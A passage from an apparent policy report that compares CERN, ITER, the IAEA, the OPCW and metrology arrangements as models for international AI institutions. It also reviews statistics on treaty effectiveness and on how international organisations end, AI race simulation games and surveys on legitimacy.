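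The treaty did keep the members together. The United States left the project in 1998, before the treaty, over its €10 billion price, and returned in 2003. After the agreement took effect in 2007, no member could give notice to withdraw for ten years, and any that left would still owe its share of the construction cost. Russia, China and the United States were still members when the Council met in June 2026, despite the war in Ukraine. But the binding promise to pay did not ensure that members paid on time. In 2014 the head of the American project office warned that the government's request for only $150 million for the following year would delay the work further.

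### The measurement institutes

National measurement institutes maintain their countries' standards for units such as the kilogram, volt and second. If a German laboratory certifies a weight and an American buyer does not trust the certificate, someone has to measure the weight again. In October 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement to avoid such repeat measurements. They worked within the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty, but the arrangement itself is not a treaty. Each institute still answers to its own government and pays for its own measurements.

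When institutes compare mass standards, one acts as the pilot and sends the same metal weight to each participant in turn. Each institute measures it and reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The pilot then calculates a reference value. Suppose the reference is 5 micrograms above a kilogram and one institute reports 30 micrograms above, a difference of 25 micrograms. If the uncertainty of that difference is 40 micrograms, the result is consistent with the institute's claimed precision, but if it is only 15, the institute has overstated its precision and must find the fault or claim less precision. A public international database lists the differences by institute, along with what each institute can reliably measure.

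About 100 countries now take part. An institute that performs badly faces no fine, but its government and its country's exporters can read the result, and other institutes can object to its claims. The system can also handle disagreements between the best laboratories. After scientists redefined the kilogram in 2019, the most precise experiments differed by more than their stated uncertainties could explain. Since February 2021 the institutes have used a consensus value while they look for the cause.

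The arrangement did not need a stronger legal form, because every participant benefited when others accepted its certificates and had nothing to gain from an inaccurate kilogram. AI institutes could copy the method in their joint tests by giving every team the same model and publishing how far the scores differ. Choosing a reference value might be harder for them, because a model's score depends on the instructions and tools each team gives it, while a metal weight hardly changes between laboratories.

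### The Baruch Plan and the IAEA

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. At the end of the year ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposal, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

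Hatz summarises two explanations for the loss of support. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute it to the growing Cold War, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. Under Baruch's timetable, other countries would have given up their own programmes while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more, and better voting rules would not have changed that. Any AI treaty that froze development while one country was ahead would face a similar problem.

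In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed something more modest, an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they did not use its help for weapons. Governments approved the Statute of this agency, the IAEA, in October 1956, and it took effect the next year. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. Most states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons.

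A Board of Governors from 35 countries runs the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) between the yearly meetings of all members. The Board designates some of its members, chiefly those most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Member states pay according to a scale based on the UN's, and the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget. If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director-general, who informs the Board. The Board can demand a remedy, suspend assistance and refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

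NPT inspections have mainly checked each country's accounts of its nuclear material. Inspectors add a plant's opening stock of plutonium to what it receives, subtract what it ships out, and compare the result with what is left. Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 290 kg at the end. Ten kilograms are missing, which is more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But if the plant can measure its throughput only to within 1%, the error can reach 80 kg, and the inspectors cannot tell theft from measurement error. So they also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

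The accounts also failed to reveal what a state had never declared. Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while some of its secret weapons work went on in other buildings there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go wherever they wanted. They found a large programme to enrich uranium, partly by a method that dated from the Manhattan Project.

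The legal form was only partly to blame, because the agreements already allowed special inspections at undeclared places and the agency had not used this power to look for hidden programmes. Its members did not want inspectors moving freely through their own industries, and it had no independent intelligence on where to look. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare much more, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit other locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to detect traces of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Brazil and Argentina are among those that have not signed one.

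Inspectors did better in North Korea, but their findings did not stop it from getting a bomb. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The United States supplied satellite pictures of two suspicious sites, and the Board demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board referred the case to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only called on North Korea to comply. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors and the Board had done what the treaty required, but the great powers could not agree on how to respond.

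### The OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention went further than the NPT by banning a whole class of weapons for every member, including the great powers, and requiring them to destroy what they had. It opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in April 1997, and the OPCW began inspections that June. All members meet once a year and elect an Executive Council of 41, which needs the votes of two-thirds of its members to decide matters of substance. The OPCW has a budget of about €80 million a year, but states with chemical weapons pay for destroying them.

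On paper, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to do so. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The state may cover equipment and remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours to inspect the site.

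No OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser might have to reveal how it knew, it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and the accused could ask for an inspection in return. These political risks explain the lack of requests better than the legal text does, since the rule that blocking an inspection takes 31 votes is unusually strong. An AI treaty could avoid some of these risks by letting the inspectorate choose sites itself, as the OPCW does for many of its routine visits to chemical companies.

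Routine inspection has worked well. Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors watched their destruction. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention had set a deadline of 2007, which members could extend to 2012, but both countries missed the later date too. Leaking munitions and local opposition to incinerators slowed the work, and Russia needed foreign money. Both countries had also decided that they no longer needed these weapons, and verification is much easier when a state does not want to keep what it is giving up.

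Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons only after the United States threatened to bomb it over a sarin attack that killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. Russia, Syria's ally, agreed on a disarmament plan with Washington, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. But the declaration was incomplete. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in April 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate later that year.

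OPCW members responded in 2018 with a majority vote that gave the organisation's staff the power to identify who had carried out an attack. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither decision could make the Syrian government reveal what chemical weapons it still had. After rebels overthrew it in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine.

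### Whether inspectors could count AI

Proposals for an IAEA for AI assume that inspectors would have something to check, but several of the studies that Hatz reviewed object that inspectors can't weigh software as they weigh plutonium. An inventory check would reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium but not the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. The thief can then make any number of further copies.

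The usual reply to doubts about verifying AI agreements is that inspectors can count the chips that train the models. Baker, whose study of nuclear arms verification is included in Hatz's review, thinks the problems for AI might become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, if inspectors focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance.

If a country owned ten million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could repeat GPT-4's training in under three days, assuming each completed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A small percentage error would therefore matter as much for chips as for plutonium. But 8 kg of plutonium takes up less than half a litre, while 100,000 running chips would need roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, plus cooling. Inspectors could look for the power supply. A government could avoid detection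 this way by splitting the chips among many small sites, but training would then be slower and more complicated.

Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on AI hardware, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Counting chips would also show only how much computing a state could do, not what it uses them for, since the same data centre can answer customers' questions one day and train a prohibited model the next. A data centre is more like a chemical factory than a uranium store, because the factory is legal and inspectors have to check what it makes. OPCW inspectors can take a sample from a pipe, but AI inspectors would need trustworthy records of the computations, or a way to repeat parts of them, without copying the model or the customers' data. Hickey, another author in the review, concludes from nuclear treaties that states should make permitted and restricted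 systems easier to tell apart before they try to verify an agreement.

Counting chips therefore works better for a limit on very large training runs than for rules about how people use a finished model. Iraq's hidden programme is also a reason to search for undeclared chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, instead of relying on a voluntary register.

### Slow starts and major powers

| Body | Early proposal | Text signed or approved | In force | Work begins |
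|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1949 | 1953 | 1954 | First accelerator in 1957 |
| ITER | 1985 | 2006 | 2007 | Research planned for 2034 |
| Measurement arrangement | Mid-1990s | 1999 | 1999 | Institutes were already comparing standards |
| IAEA | 1946, then 1953 | 1956 | 1957 | First inspection in 1962 |
| OPCW | 1984 (US draft treaty) | 1993 | 1997 | First inspections in 1997 |

Nuclear inspections began 16 years after Baruch's proposal and nine after Eisenhower's, and chemical inspections began 13 years after the American draft. On the same timetable, inspections under an AI treaty would begin in the late 2030s. Negotiators could save time by using what already exists, as the measurement institutes did. Early preparation also helped the OPCW. A preparatory commission hired and trained its inspectors in the four years between the treaty's signature and its entry into force, so inspections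 could start within weeks of the treaty taking effect.

CERN managed without either superpower as a member because European states had enough money and physicists. The international inspectorates could not do without the superpowers. The IAEA depends on the Security Council to act on referrals, and its searches have depended on other governments' intelligence. The OPCW's leadership was also vulnerable. In 2002 the United States, then the organisation's largest contributor, wanted the director-general, José Bustani, removed, and members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the post.

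A treaty agency can move quickly when the major powers agree. The first inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reached Damascus on 1 October 2013, 17 days after the United States and Russia announced their plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. They could do so because the OPCW already had trained staff and a tested procedure. An AI inspectorate would need both before an emergency, as well as the consent of at least the United States and China.

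## What statistics on treaties and organisations show

CERN, the IAEA and the OPCW still exist, but more than a third of the organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005 had ceased to exist by 2015. Studies that count hundreds of treaties and organisations include the failed and obscure ones, so they give a better idea of what usually happens than a few well-known examples do. But they leave out most of the detail, because bodies as different as the OPCW and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group each count as a single entry.

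### Whether treaties change anything

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined results from decades of research. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of the studies reported results in enough detail to combine. Mathieu Poirier, another team member, told the science magazine Nautilus that they analysed 53 treaties.

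The treaties fell into six fields: trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, and security. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters wanted. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction in the other five fields. The plan it had published beforehand, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparisons by field and by strength of enforcement, so the team is less likely to have chosen those comparisons after seeing the results.

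The original studies measured different things, such as trade flows, health and child labour. To compare them, the team turned each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). If a treaty raises trade by 4% with a standard error of 2%, Z is 2, which researchers usually count as significant. But a rise of 0.4% with a standard error of 0.2% also gives a Z of 2. The method is therefore better at showing whether researchers could detect an effect than how much a treaty achieved. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, accept that some treaties may only seem ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. An average for a whole field can also hide a success, such as the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

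The team compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific consequence such as a financial sanction or expulsion, was associated with better results. This is discouraging for AI treaties that would provide for inspections and publication but not penalties. However, the result for oversight in general may not apply to OPCW inspections. OPCW inspectors take samples inside factories, while oversight of a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads reports governments have written about themselves. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because their members could already withdraw market access from each other.

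Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five as more effective. This fits Barrett's prediction that a treaty open to every state will require little of its members. Treaties from economic organisations had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. But economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so this may again just be the difference between fields.

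Treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that treaties work more through the attention and social pressure of negotiations than through law. If so, governments could get much of the benefit of an AI treaty before it is legally binding. But the same pattern would appear if governments changed their behaviour first and signed afterwards.

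### Why compliance can mislead

States choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to tell what a treaty has changed. In a made-up example, 100 states consider a treaty that requires outside experts to test frontier models before release. Forty would do this anyway, and they all sign. Ten more sign to please an ally, and two of those start testing because of the treaty.

| Made-up example | Would test anyway | Test because of the treaty | Do not test | Total |
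|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Other states | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Among signatories, 84% comply, compared with none of the other states. A researcher who took this difference as the treaty's effect would conclude that the treaty made 42 states comply, when it changed the behaviour of only two.

Selection can also make a useful treaty look useless or even harmful, because states tend to negotiate about problems that are severe or getting worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 states with many AI developers each have ten serious incidents a year, and they sign a treaty that cuts this to eight. Another 20 states with few developers and no treaty have three each. The treaty looks harmful because the signatories still have five more incidents each than the others. Comparing the signatories with their own past would show the improvement. But if the spread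 of AI would otherwise have raised their incidents to 12 and the treaty held them at ten, that comparison would show no change.

The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments mostly kept their word. Jana von Stein replied that the promise had mainly attracted governments that would have behaved that way anyway. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins agreed that this selection was a problem but disputed von Stein's statistical method. They also argued that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, as the treaty in the table does.

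A treaty's estimated effect can depend heavily on the method used, as studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child show. Hoffman and colleagues linked the convention to more harmful effects than any other treaty, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments signed it for diplomatic rewards and faced few consequences for breaking it. If so, the convention may have attracted bad governments rather than made them worse. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* describes an earlier analysis by Simmons that tried to correct for this kind of selection. She found a weak benefit for measles vaccination and none for another common vaccine.

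The same cause may explain part of the enforcement result. A government that expects to break a rule will resist a penalty for breaking it, so the treaties with penalties may be those whose members already meant to comply. In a related argument, George Downs and two colleagues warned in 1996 that high compliance often means a treaty requires little more than states would have done without it. Adding sanctions to an AI treaty might therefore keep out the governments that most need restraining. The result from Hoffman and colleagues is a reason to try enforcement, but it does not show how the United States or China would respond.

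### How organisations end

Researchers can establish whether an organisation survives more easily than whether it works. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined 561 organisations founded since 1815 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them lasted less than 20.

Many of these deaths were reorganisations. Sixty-one organisations gave way to a successor, as the League of Nations did to the UN, and 40 merged with another body or became part of one. Members formally dissolved 58, and 48 gradually stopped operating without a decision to close them. Only four ended because their treaties expired. About 20% of the 561 therefore ended without a successor or merger, which helps explain why other scholars write that international organisations rarely die. Large organisations die even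 less often. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found only 21 deaths of major organisations in two centuries.

International organisations end mostly in times of upheaval. In the 1940s, 29% of those in existence ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In a later study, *What Kills International Organizations?* (2021), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni again found that outside shocks were a leading cause of organisations ending.

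The type of work also mattered. After allowing for region, scope and number of members, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that a security organisation was about 80% more likely than an economic one to end in a given year without a merger or successor. A technical or scientific organisation was about half as likely as an economic one to end this way. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, a technical body founded in 1875, survived both world wars. On this evidence, a body that compares methods for testing AI is more likely to last than one that enforces a pause.

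However, doing technical work doesn't protect an organisation if that work matters to armies. European governments set up a conference in 1882 to make their railway equipment compatible. It formally survived the First World War, but armies moved troops by rail, and the rivalry between France and Germany left it practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. Testing whether an AI model can break into computer networks is also technical work with military uses.

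Global organisations died less often than regional ones (28% against 41%), and those with more members were more likely to last. In the regression, European organisations had seven times the risk of dying that global ones had, but regional bodies also tend to be smaller and to restrict who may join, and the model cannot fully separate the effects of these features. Successful organisations also attract members, so size may be a result of survival as well as a cause. Still, large organisations last longer, while the treaty research suggests that small groups negotiate more effective treaties. This makes it hard for designers to choose a size, though an organisation may last partly because it requires little of its members.

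Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured how active international economic organisations had been since 1950. About 52% were working and 10% were essentially dead. The other 38%, which she calls zombies, still existed but did very little. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy independently. An AI inspectorate would probably need both even more than a trade body does, since it would compete with AI companies for staff.

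In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) uses a newer framework that judges organisations against their own past, by whether they meet and what they produce. She argues that a dormant organisation can be worth keeping because it preserves legal powers and contacts at low cost. The body that coordinated American aid to Europe after the Second World War kept meeting in the late 1950s, when it had little left to do, and its members used it to negotiate its replacement, the OECD. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep its legal powers through a quiet decade, but its testing methods would go out of date much sooner.

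### Threats to leave and actual exits

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, of which 387 were withdrawals and the rest suspensions. This comes to three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, with no upward trend. By some calculations, governments carry out about one in ten of their threats to leave, and about half of those that leave come back.

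These figures suggest that governments mostly use withdrawal to bargain. The United States threatened in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, but stayed after winning lower costs. States were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of other members or if they were losing power. They were no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. This is encouraging for a treaty with penalties, although states that object to penalties may never have joined those organisations.

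The count of withdrawals stops in 2022, so it cannot show whether the pattern has changed since. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of these are among the roughly 90 formal organisations it belongs to. They also find it reassuring that states often return, but returns can take a long time. The United States left UNESCO in the 1980s and came back in 2003, then left in 2018 and came back in 2023, and a third exit takes effect at the end of 2026. An agreement to pause AI development could hardly wait five years, let alone twenty, for one of the two leading powers to return.

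An organisation can usually survive the loss of a member. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubted that there was a general link between withdrawal and death, though they found a higher risk when founding members leave. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a later working paper, found that the risk also grows with the share of members leaving. When the dominant state in a region left, however, the organisation tended to survive, and many of these states later returned. Powerful states may be more willing to leave organisations that they expect to be able to rejoin. Survival is also a low standard for an AI treaty body, because it could keep its staff and meetings after the United States left but would no longer restrain most of the leading developers.

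### Informal bodies and lead states

These counts of deaths and exits cover only formal organisations, which have at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They exclude the G7 and G20, which have no permanent secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal call such bodies informal intergovernmental organisations, whose members share explicit expectations and meet regularly but do not create an independent staff. A consortium of AI institutes can be closer to this type than to the IAEA, so its chances of survival could be quite different from those of the technical organisations that did well in these counts.

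Governments have founded fewer formal organisations since the late 1980s than they did in the 1960s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that newer kinds of organisation may have taken their place. Charles Roger, in *The Origins of Informality* (2020), attributes the turn to informal bodies mainly to domestic politics in powerful states, where political divisions make treaties harder to approve. The same divisions would favour a consortium for AI, but governments can choose a form because it is easy to agree on rather than because it works. It is also harder to tell when an informal body has ended, because it has no formal organisation to dissolve and ends when governments lose interest in it.

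Lead-state coalitions have even less statistical evidence behind them. Broner, Martin and colleagues study dominant powers, treaties and trade, and find that countries aligned with the dominant power are more integrated with it and with its other partners. This supports the idea that a leader can organise cooperation among its followers, at least when everyone gains from trade. The finding does not show whether a leader can persuade followers to give up something valuable or will keep its own promises to them.

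None of the datasets contains an agreement to limit the training of frontier AI, so any forecast of how one would perform depends on which older treaties we compare it with. A treaty that gave members AI chips in return for restraint would partly resemble both trade treaties, which have the best record, and security treaties, for which Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect. The agreement between the United States and China that Scher and colleagues propose fits neither group well. It would also fall outside both studies until its council admitted a third state, because Hoffman and colleagues covered only treaties among three or more countries and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni covered only organisations with at least three members.

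## Simulation exercises and surveys on legitimacy

Governments have not yet had to keep an agreement that limits frontier AI, but people can act one out in an afternoon through a simulation exercise. Players take the roles of ministers or company directors and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. Their choices can suggest how an agreement might form or fail. They are weak evidence of whether the public would accept the body that enforced it, which surveys can measure more directly.

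### A race on the tabletop

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 sessions that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses. Five had 20 to 60 players and took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least ten sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

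Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among different technologies. All the teams commit to their moves at the same time and can keep them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens based on scores for each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and often rolls dice as well. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, whether it is safe also depends partly on a dice roll.

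If the American and Chinese teams sign a treaty to slow development, for example, the facilitator secretly asks each team whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is easier if the teams have put little effort into verification. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI or develop it jointly, and in those, at least one team with large research resources usually cheated.

Cooperation arose more often within a country than between countries. The Chinese government team tended to nationalise its company or plan with it at the same table. The American team formed partnerships with companies, and the companies often kept the final say over deployment. Talks between the two blocs tended to come near the end of the game, when there was too little time to agree on terms. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Teams also stole model weights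 or research secrets in nearly every game, so a lead could disappear in one turn.

No team ever delayed deployment because of a safety concern, although many of the players cared about safety and the facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. The format may help explain this, since players risked only losing a game, and a roll of the dice makes a more exciting ending than delaying deployment.

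The games that ended well usually had early coordination between states, and some had a pause before the most advanced systems arrived. The facilitators came to think that each side needed a guarantee that its own form of government would survive if the other side won the race. Without one, even a well-tested Chinese or American system could look like a mortal threat to the other country. The published designs for AI institutions concentrate on votes, computing limits and inspections, which would not relieve this fear on their own.

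### Assumptions built into the games

The game's rules partly explain some of its results, including the finding that governments react too slowly. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. They also set the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

The end of the game creates another bias, because a team that cheats on what players know is the last turn can't suffer for it later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain restraint because each can respond to what the other does. Real governments also expect to deal with each other again, unless they think the winner of an AI race will never have to bargain with anyone. The game comes close to assuming that governments think this.

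The choice of teams matters even more when comparing lead-state coalitions, consortia and treaty bodies. In early versions, the designers tried adding actors without advanced AI research. These actors had few moves and hardly changed the outcome, so the standard game leaves them out. This may be realistic, but it means nobody plays Britain's AI Security Institute or the board of an inspectorate. The games can suggest why a deal between Washington and Beijing might fail, but they cannot show whether a consortium would do better.

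Players also have to imagine governments they have never worked for. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were fully remote. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the team playing China acted more consistently than the team playing the United States and took AI safety at least as seriously. They also report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and agreements. Both results reflect the expectations of a mostly Western, well-educated group of players. Even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties.

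The games provide limited evidence of how often events occurred. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and later interpreted the results. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly report that something happened "often" or "in a few games". They did not randomly assign groups to different rules, so the games were not controlled experiments. The authors acknowledge most of these limits and recommend that other teams build their own games.

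### Officials in a simulated cabinet

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises that involve more people with government experience. Players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor presents a crisis involving advanced AI and asks the group to recommend a response. Girven, one of the researchers involved, counts 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session.

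The crises vary widely, as three reports titled *Infinite Potential* show. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, and Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover another called Two Moonshots. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held the largest of these sets, ten sessions in which 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts had to deal with a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create.

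Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have taken part in similar exercises, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Each country held one session, in which 15 to 20 officials acted as members of a cabinet. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed the programme together and based it on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The organisers therefore worked much like a consortium, with a shared method and a separate session for each government.

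These players know more about how a government decides than most players of Intelligence Rising do. But every session includes only one national government. Its members can recommend a call to Beijing or a joint halt with allies, but there is no Chinese or allied team to refuse, demand something in return or cheat. A tally of such recommendations would show how often officials wanted to coordinate, but not how often coordination worked.

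RAND's format could support an experiment in which 26 groups face a dangerous model with an American-led coalition in place and another 26 face the same model with a treaty inspectorate. The organisers could then compare how often each set ordered a halt. If about half the groups ordered one, however, a difference of less than roughly 27 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Exercises of this size could reveal a very large advantage for one form but would probably miss a moderate one.

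### When a body has the right to decide

A real government might obey a decision it dislikes because it accepts another body's right to make it. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when an international institution has that right, which is what legitimacy means in the normative sense. On their account, a legitimate body gives those under its rules a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they think a particular rule is good. If an inspectorate orders a halt a week before a model's release, the company's home state may well doubt the evidence, but it has not accepted the inspectorate's authority if it obeys only when the evidence convinces it.

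Buchanan and Keohane argue that states' consent is not enough to make a global institution legitimate. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so their signatures do not show that the people affected have agreed. Weak states may also sign because they have no tolerable alternative. However, requiring global institutions to be as democratic as national governments would rule out almost all of them. Buchanan and Keohane also do not require a legitimate institution to be fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and often need working institutions to make progress towards it.

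By Buchanan and Keohane's own standard, democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. It should not violate basic human rights, it should achieve more than any feasible alternative, and it should keep to its own goals and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough reliable information to judge it and challenge its aims. An institution that does better on these criteria has a stronger claim to legitimacy, but Buchanan and Keohane do not present them as a permanent test that every body must pass in full. The table applies the criteria to the three pure forms.

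| Criterion | Lead-state arrangement | Consortium | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democratic states | Partners may leave, but dependence on the leader makes this hard | Strong, since members can leave at will | Clear at ratification; later depends on rules for exit and review |
| Basic human rights | No outside check on the leader | Little direct risk, since it cannot compel anyone | Depends on limits to searches and penalties |
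| Better than feasible alternatives | Strong in an emergency, if the leader acts | Strong for testing, weak for stopping a release | Strong only if the main AI powers join |
| Keeping to its own goals and rules | Weak, since nobody can hold the leader to them | Members can check each other but not compel | Depends on whether members let its organs act |
| Information that outsiders can challenge | Weak if the leader keeps results secret | Several institutes can compare results, if companies allow it | Strong if the treaty requires publication and outside review |

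A lead-state arrangement does worst on the criteria about controlling the lead state. If the American testing centre played down a danger that foreign institutes had found, those institutes could not tell whether it was following its evidence or its instructions to guard against foreign regulation. A consortium looks better partly because it claims so little authority. Its members need no strong justification to compare test results, but they would need one to pause training runs, a power that Scholefield and colleagues propose for a network of institutes.

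Treaty bodies vary the most. An agreement governed only by the United States and China would have the continuing consent of just one democracy, even though it limited what people everywhere could build. The proposal by Scher and colleagues also relies on informants and interviews with researchers, so it would need detailed rules to protect basic rights. But if such a treaty were the only feasible way to prevent a disaster, that would count heavily in its favour. The same argument could justify an American-led coalition for a few years while states negotiated something better, though it would weaken once a better arrangement was feasible.

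Openness is the most awkward criterion to apply to AI. A report that explains how a model helped someone attack a power grid could help the next attacker. But if officials keep the whole report secret, outsiders have to trust the body that wrote it. Governments could let security-cleared scientists from several countries, none of them employed by the inspectorate, read the full evidence and publish their verdict. These scientists could then challenge a finding without revealing how to repeat the attack.

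### What the public responds to

Survey experiments test what makes people accept an institution, whether or not it meets Buchanan and Keohane's standard. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different description of an institution, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the researchers can usually attribute differences between the groups' average answers to the descriptions.

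*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment on the UN Security Council, the International Monetary Fund and the UN climate convention, with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. It tested whether people cared about democratic qualities, expertise and effectiveness, and fairness, both in how these bodies made decisions and in what they achieved. All three mattered for both procedures and results. An AI inspectorate that stopped dangerous releases could therefore still lose support if people thought it treated some countries unfairly.

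More qualities mattered for the IMF than for the Security Council, and the fewest mattered for the climate convention. *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* suggests that people's existing beliefs about climate change largely determine their opinion of climate bodies. If opinion on AI divides in a similar way, better voting rules will win over few opponents. An AI body might have more influence over its reputation if it starts before most people have formed an opinion on AI.

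Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority May...*, tested whether people object when a country gives up control, a question that matters more directly for a treaty body. In February 2016 they surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States about a "Global Climate Conference" of 190 countries, which would decide how much each country had to cut its emissions. Each person read one of four versions, which varied whether the conference decided by consensus or by majority, and whether the national legislature had to approve the result or it would apply automatically. About 400 people in each country read each version.

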